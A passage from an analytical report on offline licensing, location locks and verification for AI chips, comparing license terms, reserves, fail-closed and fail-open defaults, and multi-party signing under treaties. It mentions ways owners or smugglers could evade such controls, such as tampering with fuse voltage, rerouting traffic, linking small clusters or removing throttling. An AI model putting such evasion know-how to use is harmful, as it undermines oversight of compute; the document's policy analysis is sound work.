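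Petrie also outlines a block that would avoid the problem. It combines a permanent block ID with a count of the licenses it has used, instead of generating a random number. The authorizer could predict these numbers and sign replies months ahead for the owner to store. Petrie proposes the design for a different reason, which is that it is hard to verify that a random number generator really is random. Each block would need about 2,000 fuses to count daily licenses for five years. Petrie warns that an attacker might keep the count from advancing by interfering with the voltage source that blows the fuses.

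An owner state that wanted to hold licenses in reserve would have to insist that every block on the chip accept licenses signed in advance. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block so that no one flaw defeats them all. But if even a modest share of the essential circuits sat behind blocks that needed a fresh reply, the chip would fail after a power cut.

| | Firmware design | Embedded design, main version |
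|---|---|---|
| Each license is tied to | a chip ID and a rising license ID | a random number from each block |
| Licenses stored in advance | yes | no |
| Left after a power cut | all unused licenses | nothing |
| Authorizer's public key | can be replaced by an update | fixed at manufacture |
| Chips already sold | possibly covered | not covered |

With the public key fixed in the circuits, no update can switch the chips to a different authorizer, which removes one route for sabotage. But if every copy of the matching private key were destroyed, nobody could license the chips again, so Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in widely separated places.

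A state that has the chips in its own laboratories could probably break either lock eventually. Petrie designed the embedded version mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and calls resistance to a government the more ambitious goal. The locks would still delay a government, perhaps much longer with thousands of blocks to defeat than with one firmware check. A government that plans to break a treaty can start work on the lock years ahead. One that only fears a cutoff could do the same as a precaution, but if its rivals found out, they would probably think it was preparing to cheat.

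### Locks that depend on location

A license shows that the authorizer approved a chip, but not where the chip is. The shell company in Malaysia could send its chips to China and keep applying for licenses in its own name, passing the files to and from China. In the firmware paper, Petrie proposes random inspections, after which the authorizer would stop licensing any missing chips. A location lock would do this automatically.

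A location lock uses the same measurement as the tracking in the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that tracking software "couldn't alter performance or disable operations", but a location lock can also restrict the chip. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, the chip's guarantee processor contacts a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, and times the reply. If the reply is too slow or never comes, the chip goes into a restricted mode.

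A landmark's failure to reply thus works like a refused license. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the request identifies the chip, whoever runs the landmark can shut down that chip by not answering. In some ways this is worse for the owner than a license, because a landmark has to reply over a live connection and nobody can store its replies. A cut undersea cable could stop the chip during a crisis unless the chip allowed a long grace period.

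A lock also makes slow connections dangerous. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that a smuggler could send traffic by a roundabout route to obscure a chip's location. In a system that only tracks chips, the resulting delay just makes the chip look suspicious. With a lock, it would stop the chip, so anyone able to slow a compliant data center's connection could disable its chips without compromising the landmark or any key.

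The authorizer could allow more time for replies, but that would weaken enforcement. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the lock accepted round-trip times of up to 10 milliseconds, a smuggler with an unusually direct link could pass from up to 1,000 kilometers away from the landmark.

Petrie and colleagues propose two remedies for abuse by the landmark's operator. Under the first, chips would send their requests anonymously, so that the operator couldn't tell which ones to ignore. They concede that the operator could refuse to answer any request that didn't identify its sender. Anonymity would also do little to protect a whole country, because a landmark must be fairly close to the chips it serves. An operator could shut down one country's chips by turning off the landmarks in and around it.

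The second remedy is to have chips accept replies from landmarks run by several states. If a reply from any one landmark is enough to keep the chips running, the supplier state cannot stop them alone. But a violator then needs the cooperation of only one landmark operator, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that whoever controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. Requiring replies from more than one state would make cheating harder but give each state more power to stop the chips. The same trade-off arises when several governments sign licenses.

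For a state that owns chips and fears their supplier, one landmark controlled by a friendly party is probably more useful than anonymity. The landmark would have to be in place, and its public key stored in the chips, before the crisis.

### What exists in 2026

Location checking is the closest of these technologies to ordinary use. Avellar and Grunewald write that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. Nvidia's version measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs, so an American company would operate the first landmarks. Any lock later built on them would at first lack the protection of having landmarks in several states.

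Nvidia also sells part of what a license scheme would need. Its Fleet Intelligence service, now generally available, includes attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and firmware. Nvidia says customers can use this to confirm that their chips are genuine and unaltered. An authorizer could use such a statement to confirm that a chip runs the licensing firmware and cannot go back to an older version.

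Licensing a processor's features is not new either. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra functions on Intel's processors for a fee. It had to deter customers from using features they hadn't paid for, which is much easier than resisting a government.

No working prototype of either Petrie design is publicly known. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips could have it within a year. Petrie relied on public documents, which suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features but don't show how many spare fuses it has. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's rollback protection is probably too weak, in which case the scheme might need new chips.

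Once finished, the update would still have to be installed on chips that people already own. Petrie suggests that governments could require this by law, or offer easier approval of future purchases to owners who do it. The maker could also make the warranty depend on it. Owners who feared a cutoff would have good reason to refuse, and smugglers would have even more reason. The firmware design could reach existing chips sooner than any other design, but mainly those whose owners cooperate.

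The embedded blocks need a new generation of chips and the help of a leading chip designer. The closest demonstration is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), which wrote and verified the circuit design of an off-switch for two GPU platforms but did not make a physical chip. The switch takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. It responds to a coded signal instead of an expired license, so the thesis shows that such circuits can be small but does not show that a license scheme would work. Forzani also tried hiding the signal in ordinary sentences for the AI model to process, and found that statistical analysis could detect those sentences.

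Some policy proposals are ahead of the engineering. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a plan for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", but acknowledge that not all its mechanisms are ready, particularly those that need hardware changes. Newsroom America's description of Foster's planned licensing bill fits both a chip that stores months of licenses and one that needs a fresh reply after every restart, and foreign buyers would have far more to fear from the second.

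## How long a license should last

When an authorizer stops renewing licenses, the chips keep working until their existing licenses run out. This delay is the same whatever the authorizer's reason for refusing, so it protects a violator from a legitimate authority for as long as it would protect an owner state from a hostile supplier.

### Counting the days after a refusal

Let a license last *L* days, and let the owner hold a reserve of unused licenses that would run every chip for another *R* days. Suppose also that renewals fall evenly across the calendar. On the day of the refusal, some chips then have almost a full term left and others have almost nothing. All of them keep running for *R* days. After that, the working share falls in a straight line and reaches zero on day *R* + *L*. On any day *t* in between, it is

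> 1 − (*t* − *R*)/*L*

| Share of chips still working | *L* = 7, *R* = 0 | *L* = 90, *R* = 0 | *L* = 90, *R* = 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day 3 | 57% | 97% | 100% |
| Day 7 | 0 | 92% | 100% |
| Day 30 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| Day 90 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Day 135 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Day 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average running time per chip | 3.5 days | 45 days | 135 days |

This simple model assumes that the authorizer refuses every renewal from the same day onward, that all the chips run constantly and have equal reserves, and that no power cut erases the time left on a license.

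The assumption about the calendar matters a good deal, because if every chip renewed on the same day each quarter, a hostile supplier would wait and refuse just before that day. With no reserve, all the chips would then stop almost at once, despite their 90-day licenses. Isolated data centers that receive licenses by courier face this risk because their licenses arrive in batches. They should count as *R* only what they still hold just before a delivery.

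### What the same days are worth to a violator

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a government with 100,000 H100s starts one anyway. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, the run takes 29 days. The other parties notice on the first day and refuse to renew any licenses. With weekly licenses and no reserve, the government completes about 12 percent of the run before its last chip stops. With 90-day licenses and no reserve, it finishes around day 36, although 40 percent of its chips have stopped by then. With 90-day licenses and a 90-day reserve, the refusal doesn't slow the run, and the chips have enough time left for three more runs of the same size.

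Long licenses do much less harm to the enforcement of export controls, because investigators can take years to expose a smuggler's shell company and a few more months make less difference. CNAS (2025) writes that owners replace AI chips only every three to four years. If smuggled chips are useful for three years and investigators need one year to find them, weekly licenses deny the smuggler nearly all of the remaining two years of use. Licenses of 90 days with a 90-day reserve give the smuggler an average of 135 days of use after the chips are found, but still deny more than four fifths of the time that weekly licenses would.

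How long a reserve lasts also depends on whether licenses count clock cycles or expire on a calendar date. A state under a cutoff may need only a tenth of its chips for hospitals, banks and the army, but need them for a long time. If licenses count clock cycles, a state with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 at a time and stretch a 90-day reserve to 900 days. Such rationing helps a violator less, because a training run needs a fixed amount of computing and rationing doesn't increase the total the reserve allows. If licenses expire on a calendar date, leaving chips idle doesn't extend the reserve.

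Licenses that count use therefore help a besieged owner somewhat. Petrie and Aarne see this way of counting as a risk because an operator could secretly save up running time by leaving chips idle, so they suggest requiring usage reports.

### The terms that designers have in mind

The terms in published designs range from half a day to three months. Some are recommendations, and others are only assumptions in a calculation.

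| Design | License or update lasts | Half the chips stop after (no reserve) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Embedded off-switch, renewal rate assumed in a calculation | half a day | 6 hours |
| Embedded off-switch, variant that counts licenses with fuses | 1 day | 12 hours |
| Firmware design, example license | 6.8 days | 3.4 days |
| Embedded off-switch, variant without cryptography | 1 month | 15 days |
| FlexHEG, early firmware | 1 month | 15 days |
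| FlexHEG, basic configuration | 3 months | 45 days |

Petrie recommends that licenses for the embedded design last days, to allow for lost connections. The monthly variant uses a longer term because its blocks share a stock of secret bits with the authorizer and each license reveals some of them, so issuing fewer licenses keeps the secret safe for longer.

The flexHEG figures are firmware lifetimes, but they work much like license terms, because a device locks down if its firmware expires before the owner installs a new version. Aarne and Petrie would start with about a month so that bug fixes reach every device quickly. They would lengthen this as the firmware became stable, and shorten it again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. Petrie and Aarne add that very frequent renewals burden operators.

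Other proposals leave the term open. CNAS described a "periodically renewed" key in 2024, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests renewing licenses for offline chips whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. Designers justify their terms by citing bug fixes, new rules, lost connections and convenience. An owner state would choose a term based on how long it could survive a hostile refusal to renew, which could make the term much longer.

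The firmware design records each used license in a spare fuse, so the number of fuses also limits how short licenses can be. Over five years, the average term must be at least 61 days with 30 fuses, 18 days with 100 or 6 days with 300. Restarts use up licenses too, so if they take 40 of 100 fuses, the other 60 licenses must last an average of 30 days.

This limit applies only to the average length of a license, so it doesn't protect the owner from a run of very short ones. After two years of 90-day licenses, a chip with 100 fuses has used about eight. The supplier could then issue daily licenses for three months, which is long enough for most crises.

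Some chips may have no spare secure memory. For these, Petrie suggests a new authorization each time the chip starts, as in the embedded design. Such a chip has no minimum license term, and its owner cannot build up a reserve.

### Stockpiles as loophole and as insurance

Petrie lists stockpiling among the attacks on the firmware design. Owners could save licenses and use them "in a situation where license approvals are halted". This is a loophole for a regulator, because the owners it most wants to stop would have the largest stocks. But a state that owns the chips would call its stock insurance against the halt in approvals it fears.

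An owner who saves up licenses without the authorizer's help loses a lot of computing. Suppose an owner receives a weekly license for each of 100,000 chips and leaves each chip switched off one week in five. The owner saves about ten licenses per chip each year, or 73 days of running time, but loses the work of 20,000 chips. Petrie proposes issuing new licenses only on proof that the chip has used the old ones, which would prevent owners from saving licenses this way.

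The authorizer knows how many licenses it has signed and, if it receives proof of use, how many remain. A supplier state could then work out how long each rival's chips would keep running without renewals, and refuse to renew when a rival's reserve was low.

A treaty or sales contract could instead fix the size of the reserve, so that both sides know it. The authorizer might promise to keep 60 days of licenses on every chip and to replace each license once the owner proves the chip has used it. But the authorizer could still break the promise by letting the reserve run down.

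A third party could hold the reserve instead. In Petrie's proposal, the regulator already signs the licenses and the chip maker's servers deliver them. A neutral state could keep a sealed stock of signed licenses and release it if the supplier refused renewals without showing that the owner had broken the rules. For 100,000 chips on weekly licenses, a 90-day stock is about 1.3 million small files, which would fit on a memory stick. The neutral state would have no signing key, so it could not create more licenses, but it could use the public key in peacetime to check that the deposited ones were validly signed. The reserve licenses would need higher ID numbers than those in everyday use, or the chips would reject them.

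With a custodian, a compliant owner would have longer before shutdown than a violator, because it would receive the deposited licenses in addition to what was left of its current ones. However, the custodian would have only days to decide who was in the right, probably under pressure from the supplier state, and a blockade might stop the delivery. The main version of the embedded design could not use such a deposit, because its chips don't accept licenses signed in advance.

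Petrie would let the authorities choose how many licenses each chip gets, so that owners have little trouble but the authorities can still halt the chips in an emergency. Neither of Petrie's two designs includes a guaranteed reserve or a custodian. Aarne and Petrie come closer to a guarantee by proposing a rule that would let other states extend an expiring update.

### Shortening the term before a crisis

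How well a license protects a chip's owner depends on the terms in force when a crisis begins. In the flexHEG proposal, each update states its own lifetime, so a supplier can follow a three-month update with a one-week update. A supplier planning a shutdown would shorten the term before refusing to renew.

Suppose the supplier starts from *L* = 90 and *R* = 90 and can change only the licenses. The supplier stops refilling the reserve, and the owner uses it up in 90 days. As the remaining 90-day licenses expire over the next 90 days, the supplier replaces each one with a weekly license. After 180 days no chip has stopped, but the supplier can shut them all down in a week.

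The owner would see this, because every license states its allowance, but it would have trouble proving hostile intent while all its chips still worked. The supplier could say that it had found a security flaw and needed to deliver fixes quickly, which is the reason Aarne and Petrie give for short lifetimes in early firmware.

A firmware update could shorten license terms faster by making the chips reject long licenses immediately. The owner could refuse the update, but if new licenses required the new firmware version, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, the owner would have at most *R* + *L* days before it had to install the update or lose the use of its chips.

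The term therefore has to be fixed before the sale, in a part of the chip that updates cannot change. The chip's circuits could, for example, give every valid license 90 days, whatever number the license contained. Petrie and Aarne point out that flaws in such fixed parts would be hard to repair. Fixing *L* also does not protect *R*, which the supplier can still run down unless a custodian holds it.

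Fixing the license term permanently would weaken enforcement over time. A forbidden training run that takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s would take about three days on a million, so a weekly license that stops it today might not stop it on a larger cluster. A reasonable compromise is to fix the term for each generation of chips. Buyers would know that the term wouldn't change for as long as they used their chips, and states could negotiate a different term for the next generation.

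### When renewal fails by accident

Licenses can also run out because of a cut cable, a broken server or a bureaucratic delay. If licenses last *L* days, the reserve covers *R* days and renewals stop for *T* days, the share of chips that stop is (*T* − *R*)/*L*, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. With no reserve, a three-day failure stops every chip on daily licenses, 43 percent of those on weekly licenses and 3 percent of those on 90-day licenses. A three-day reserve prevents all of these stoppages.

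Shorter licenses create more opportunities for failure. Over five years, a chip needs about 1,800 renewals if its licenses last a day, but only 20 if they last a quarter. If one renewal in a thousand failed, the chip would average nearly two failures on daily licenses and would probably have none on quarterly ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewals could be automatic in normal times, with refusals only in high-risk cases. That would remove most delays caused by people. If each renewal needed an official's approval, a political dispute in the supplier state could stop chips abroad. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, and an equally long break in renewals would stop almost half the chips with 90-day licenses and no reserve.

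If the connection breaks and a courier has to take its place, the firmware design needs only a one-way delivery. The embedded design needs a round trip, in which the courier carries random numbers out and brings licenses back before the current licenses, which last only a few days, run out.

When a license isn't renewed, the owner can't tell at first whether the cause is an accident or a deliberate refusal. An owner with weekly licenses has only a few days to decide whether it is under attack, and may retaliate for what was only a server failure. If it has several months left on its license, it can wait for an explanation.

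Even a small reserve would take away the supplier's easiest form of pressure, a short delay that it can deny was deliberate. With weekly licenses and no reserve, a one-week delay stops every chip. With 90-day licenses it stops 8 percent, and with a two-week reserve it stops none. A two-week reserve would weaken export controls very little. It would weaken the treaty on training runs more, since two weeks is about half the time the forbidden run needs.

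### Outlasting a refusal

In a long war, the question is whether *R* + *L* is longer than the time the owner needs to replace or unlock its chips.

China would need roughly 8 to 16 months of Huawei's output to replace American chips with the computing power of a million H100s. In the 180 days that *L* = 90 and *R* = 90 provide, it could replace between 37 and 74 percent of that computing power. States without a chipmaker would have to order from abroad and wait, and their orders may rank behind those of domestic buyers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes an American rule of January 2026 that requires exporters of H200s to China to certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American users. A state that replaces its chips every three to four years would normally replace only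 between an eighth and a sixth of them in 180 days.

How long unlocking would take is much less certain. Suppose, as an illustration, that a state with 100,000 chips needs 60 days to find a way around the lock and can then free 1,000 chips a day, starting with those that have stopped or will stop soonest. With weekly licenses and no reserve, it has no working chips from day 7 to day 60, and all of them work again by day 160. With 90-day licenses and no reserve, it never has fewer than 30,000 working chips. If it also has a 90-day reserve, it frees every chip before its license runs out, and the refusal has no effect.

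A treaty violator with the same laboratory would do just as well. So a delay long enough to protect such a state completely would also make the license useless against it. The parties would have to accept some risk of sabotage or give up on using licenses to stop that state.

For a state with neither a chipmaker nor such a laboratory, any license short enough to allow enforcement would expire before replacement chips arrived. Until then, the state could negotiate, rent computing abroad and move its essential services to any other chips it has. After the license expired, it would depend on what its chips could still do without one.

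## What the chip does when its license runs out

A chip can't detect whether its license ran out because of a violation, an attack or an accident, so its designers have to choose one response for all three. A fail-closed chip stops working. A chip in reduced operation runs at a small fraction of its normal speed. A chip with a baseline ruleset runs at full speed, but only for a limited set of uses. A fail-open chip keeps running as before.

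Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and no valid licenses left. The table shows what it could still use under each default, and how long a forbidden training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take. For illustration, the baseline ruleset here allows clusters of up to 64 connected chips.

| Default | What the owner can still use | Time to finish the training run |
|---|---|---:|
| Fail-closed | nothing | never |
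| Reduced operation, at 1 percent | the equivalent of 1,000 chips | 8 years |
| Baseline ruleset | all 100,000 chips, in separate clusters of 64 | 124 years |
| Fail-open | everything | 29 days |

On these figures, the baseline ruleset leaves the owner with far more computing power than reduced operation does, and it also delays the training run longer. But it is the hardest default to build, and it works only if the clusters stay separate.

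### Stopping altogether

Both of Petrie's license designs are fail-closed. A flexHEG is too, unless it has a baseline ruleset to fall back on.

This default gives the strongest enforcement, because the owner gains nothing by unplugging the network or ignoring the regulator. It also removes much of the reason to steal chips, since a black-market buyer would pay little for a chip that would stop within weeks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licenses for chips exported to countries where theft or illegal resale is likely.

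Failing closed is also the most useful default for sabotage. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case, in which one of the states that must sign updates secretly finds a way around the locks on its own chips. It then refuses to sign updates for anyone else, so its own chips keep running while its rivals' chips stop. The same refusal would not stop fail-open chips, which keep running when their licenses expire.

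Fail-closed chips can also stop when nobody intends it. If several states must sign each update and cannot agree on the next one, every chip may lock down. Losing the authorizer's private key would have the same effect. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, mainly to limit the damage from a stolen key. Separate keys would also limit the damage from a lost one, but they would not protect owners from a supplier that held all of them.

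### Slowing to 1 percent

In RAND's milder version of offline licensing, a chip drops to 1 percent of its computational performance when its license expires, Ansari reports. The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues allows either a shutdown or a severe slowdown.

One percent of normal capacity would be of little use to most violators. The smuggler with 2,400 chips would be left with the equivalent of 24, and would need 240,000 to make up the loss.

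An army could do much more with a slowed H100, which would still have a top speed of about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At 40 percent of that top speed, the chip would produce almost 30 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. At the same rate, an image-recognition model that needs 10<sup>11</sup> operations per picture could process 40 pictures a second, enough for one live video feed from a drone.

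At full speed, the same chip could serve a hundred times as many users or feeds, so the slowdown would badly hurt a company that sells AI services to the public. But a government in a crisis could take over all the country's chips for its most urgent work. With 100,000 slowed chips, the language model could still read about 250 million reports of 1,000 tokens each per day. With 2,000 chips, it could read only 5 million, and larger models would run more slowly in either case. Reduced operation therefore protects the armed forces quite well in a country with many chips, and civilians bear most of the loss.

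These estimates assume that only the chip's arithmetic slows down. O'Gara and colleagues note that a "throttling action" could limit a single capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them. To produce each token, the chip has to read the whole model from its memory, about 70 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. An H100's memory normally supplies around 3,350 gigabytes a second. At 1 percent of that rate, each token would take about two seconds, and a 100-token answer three and a half minutes. A buyer who is promised "1 percent" should therefore ask which capabilities that figure applies to.

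If a chip slows down when its license runs out instead of shutting off, the worst attack does less damage. But a slowdown, like a short delay in renewals, is easier to use for pressure than a total shutdown, so this default may make smaller acts of pressure more likely.

A violator can also undo reduced operation more easily than Petrie's embedded design, which disables essential circuits. A slowed chip's circuits all still work, so an owner who removes the limit gets the full speed back. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research into how owners could get around throttling on current chips.

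### Always allowing some uses

Petrie and colleagues propose that a flexHEG whose license or rules have expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset. They compare this ruleset to a bill of rights because it would guarantee some kinds of computing no matter what the authorizer did. It would allow computing too small in scale to be very dangerous, and workloads that authorities have approved as safe.

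To use the small-scale exception, a chip would have to confirm that it belonged to a small cluster. Chips could do this by encrypting all data they exchange with keys that only cluster members hold, which would keep other chips from joining. The guarantee processors would also have to limit how much data could leave the cluster, or the owner could link many small clusters into a large one. Aarne and Petrie would set the permitted size at roughly the computing power that criminals could get anyway, for example from gaming chips.

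An approved workload might be a particular model running with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. Authorities would sign it, and the chip would run it even in a large cluster. Nobody could withdraw the approval later. If authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that only run models would need no license. Owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models, and refusing to renew a license would not affect the other chips.

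This seems to remove most of the wartime value of a shutdown, since armed forces in a crisis would mostly run existing models. But letting chips run only approved workloads would not protect those forces well. A rival government is unlikely to sign a targeting model, and an army would not want to show it one. The army could still run an approved general-purpose model, but the required safeguards might block military use.

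The small-cluster rule protects armed forces much better, because it doesn't depend on what the model is for. Sixty-four H100s have about 5,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model several times over. They could also adapt a model to new conditions, for example by training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of captured documents. That would take about three minutes, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. An owner with 100,000 chips could run more than 1,500 such clusters at once.

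A limit on outgoing data would hardly affect chips that are only running a trained model. Sixty-four chips running a 70-billion-parameter model at full speed would produce less than a megabyte of text a second, and the limit would not apply to incoming data such as drone video. The limit would slow training across clusters much more, because the clusters must keep sending each other corrections to the model. One full set of corrections for a model this size is about 140 gigabytes, which would take 39 hours to send at a megabyte a second.

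New training methods are weakening this barrier. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, using methods that exchange much less data. According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of what limit on traffic between chips would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. A limit strict enough when the chip is made might be too loose a few years later.

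If the limit held, a supplier that refused to renew licenses would gain little on the battlefield in a short war, provided the owner had practiced splitting its large clusters into small ones. In a long rivalry, refusal would still stop the frontier training runs that matter most, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states would not accept being shut out of frontier development indefinitely. A baseline ruleset is therefore a better safeguard for a country that mainly runs other people's models than for China or the United States.

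Aarne and Petrie consider the baseline ruleset very challenging to build into early flexHEGs, though designers could perhaps add it later. Early devices would then fail closed, and buyers who were promised the ruleset later would have good reason to wait for it, or to ask for long licenses in the meantime.

Mistakes in the ruleset would also be hard to correct. If an authority could force owners to install a new baseline, it could shrink the baseline to nothing just before a shutdown. If it couldn't, any loophole would remain for as long as the chips worked. Even a ruleset without mistakes would become looser as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then five years from now 64 chips could do what takes 2,048 today. Authorities could safely keep the power to approve additional workloads, since that can only help the owner, but that power would not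 let them close loopholes.

Approved models could also do harm. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip can't determine whether someone is looking for flaws in a computer system to repair or exploit them. They add that people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release, when it would be too late to withdraw the approval. An owner could combine several permitted models into a more capable system, with each cluster running one part. Petrie and colleagues expect the smaller parts to perform worse, which would reduce the gain but not eliminate it.

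These objections are more serious for a treaty meant to prevent all dangerous uses of AI than for one that only limits large training runs. The narrower treaty leaves harmful uses of existing models to the police, intelligence agencies and armies, as is the case with chips that need no license.

### Carrying on as before

A fail-open chip keeps running if its license expires and no new one arrives. Only a stop command could halt it, so the government in the table could unplug the network cable to block that command and finish its training run in 29 days.

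A fail-open license can still be useful if the chip's owner wants to comply. Suppose a cloud company needs valid licenses to keep buying chips. When a license expires, the chip could alert the staff, who would look for the cause and switch the chip off themselves if the authorizer had refused to renew. If a broken cable had blocked the renewal, a hospital using the chip could keep working. A government could also use fail-open licenses to regulate companies on its own territory, since it can fine them or send inspectors.

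A fail-open design can work between states if each can see when the other has let a license expire. A guarantee processor could sign a statement such as "this chip has run without a license for twelve days" and send it to the other parties. The owner could block the statement, but its absence would also be a warning. The other parties could then stop selling chips to that state, impose sanctions or give up their own restraint.

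Petrie and colleagues' "binding commitments" apply the same idea to rules that owners choose for themselves. An owner sets its chips to follow a rule for a fixed period and cannot cancel it early. Other states can verify the commitment. The rule expires at the end of the period unless the owner has renewed it.

Suppose two states limit their training runs for 90 days at a time, and each promises to renew when 30 days remain. If one fails to renew, the other learns of it a month before the first state's chips can break the limit. Each state makes only its own commitments, so neither can disable the other's chips by withholding a signature. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the states take turns committing some of their chips, so that neither has to commit its whole stock first.

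A supplier state cannot use the mechanism to stop a rival, but its weakness is that treaty members can use it to stop a determined violator only until the violator's commitment expires. After that, the other members have to respond by other means.

### Monitoring with no power to disable

Under a verification-only agreement, governments give up all power to disable chips. The chips provide evidence of how their owners use them, and other governments decide how to respond. The location checks in the Chip Security Act are a simple, one-sided example. Aarne and Petrie describe a much broader agreement, in which states fit flexHEGs to many of their AI chips to show that they are following common rules.

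Each guarantee processor would keep signed records of what its chip had done. The processors could combine these records into a short statement, for example that no training run in a data center had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, without revealing the models or the data. In a further check, which Petrie and colleagues call "compute accounting", the owner shows that the recorded work and idle time add up to the data center's total capacity. If a third of that capacity is missing from the records, the other states know that something is wrong, even if they don't know what.

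An owner could still refuse to provide any records. Aarne and Petrie expect other states to retaliate, most likely by ending their own compliance and verification, and possibly by blocking chip sales or imposing sanctions. The agreement works like many arms control treaties, in which each side keeps its promises because it wants the other side to do the same.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to test whether this could last. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an unrestricted race for AI is worth *W*. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q* on average, so a state does better to keep it as long as

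> *W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | The agreement holds if *q* is below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie prefer the values in the second row. They base the 10 percent loosely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent or more. The value of winning is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. A government that thinks victory is worth twice as much as the agreement is tempted to cheat once its chance of winning is slightly better than even.

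Aarne and Petrie concede that the model also unrealistically treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. If losing the race were worth 0.3, for example, the limit in the second row would fall from 74 to 68 percent. The model therefore shows that an agreement could hold under plausible assumptions, but gives little idea of how likely that is.

The comparison with enforced rules is more convincing. Under a verification-only agreement, a state that catches its rival cheating can start its own training run the same day, because nothing restricts its chips. If the chips enforce the rules, a rival that has secretly learned to unlock its own can train models while the other state's chips remain locked. If unlocking those takes 60 days, the cheater gains a two-month lead. This makes *q* larger, so a state could be more tempted to cheat under enforced rules than under rules it could break at any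 time. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable.

However, if the agreement collapses, both sides have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for whatever it had banned. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and expect it to make the resulting race faster and more dangerous. In the model, the added danger raises *p* and gives both sides another reason to keep the agreement. As with nuclear deterrence, this works only while both governments believe in the danger.

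Aarne and Petrie would also change their preference if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond. Writing in April 2025, they did not find this plausible.

A chip that needs no license appeals to an owner state that fears a shutdown, because the supplier can't disable it by withholding one. But an authority that could force firmware updates could add a license requirement later. Petrie and colleagues therefore recommend a verification-only configuration with no forced updates, perhaps combined with binding commitments, as the closest practical way to keep chips free of outside control. The owner would still have to inspect the updates it chose to install.

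### Chips that go missing

A smuggler or a terrorist group can evade monitoring by hiding its chips and refusing to report. Aarne and Petrie note that the groups most likely to misuse chips are also the least likely to respond to sanctions. A government might also hide some of its chips and claim they were lost in transit or had broken down. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem".

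Suppose a state has a million H100s and reports 2 percent of them as lost. In a secret data center, those 20,000 chips could complete the forbidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 145 days. Other governments might suspect cheating, but they would hesitate to abandon a treaty over losses that could be due to ordinary carelessness.

The excuse is believable only if chips go missing fairly often, so the parties can weaken it by reducing the number of chips that go unaccounted for. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction, filming clusters with tamper-resistant cameras and requiring owners to explain any period when a chip was switched off. If honest states then lost one chip in 10,000, a loss of 2 percent would be very hard to explain. These measures would not stop any chip that had already disappeared.

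Licenses could do that, because the authorizer would stop renewing the license of any chip that went missing. Even a government that had lost chips by accident could use this to reassure the others. With 90-day licenses and no reserve, the 20,000 chips would all stop before finishing the training run. But nobody knows in advance which chips will disappear, so every chip would need a license, including those of states that had complied. An agreement that used licenses to deal with missing chips would therefore have to restore the power to disable chips, which it had given up.

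It would also need proof that nobody was still secretly licensing the missing chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that an authorizer can easily prove that it has issued a license by showing it, but proving that it hasn't issued one is much harder. A supplier state that signed all the licenses could report some of its own chips missing and keep them running.

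## Who holds the keys that renew a license

If one state signs all the licenses, it can keep its own chips running in breach of a treaty and stop everyone else's. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through signed licenses, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real authority. It lists a regulator, an escrow agent and a group of representatives as possible holders. A group is the natural choice for a treaty between rivals, since neither would trust the other with the only key.

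### Signatures and refusals

Under k-of-n signing, a license is valid only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne described the check for firmware updates, and it works the same way for licenses. The chip stores the public keys of the *n* parties. When a file arrives, the chip computes its digest and checks each attached signature. It ignores signatures from parties that aren't on the list and repeat signatures from the same party. Once it has counted *k* valid signatures, it accepts the file.

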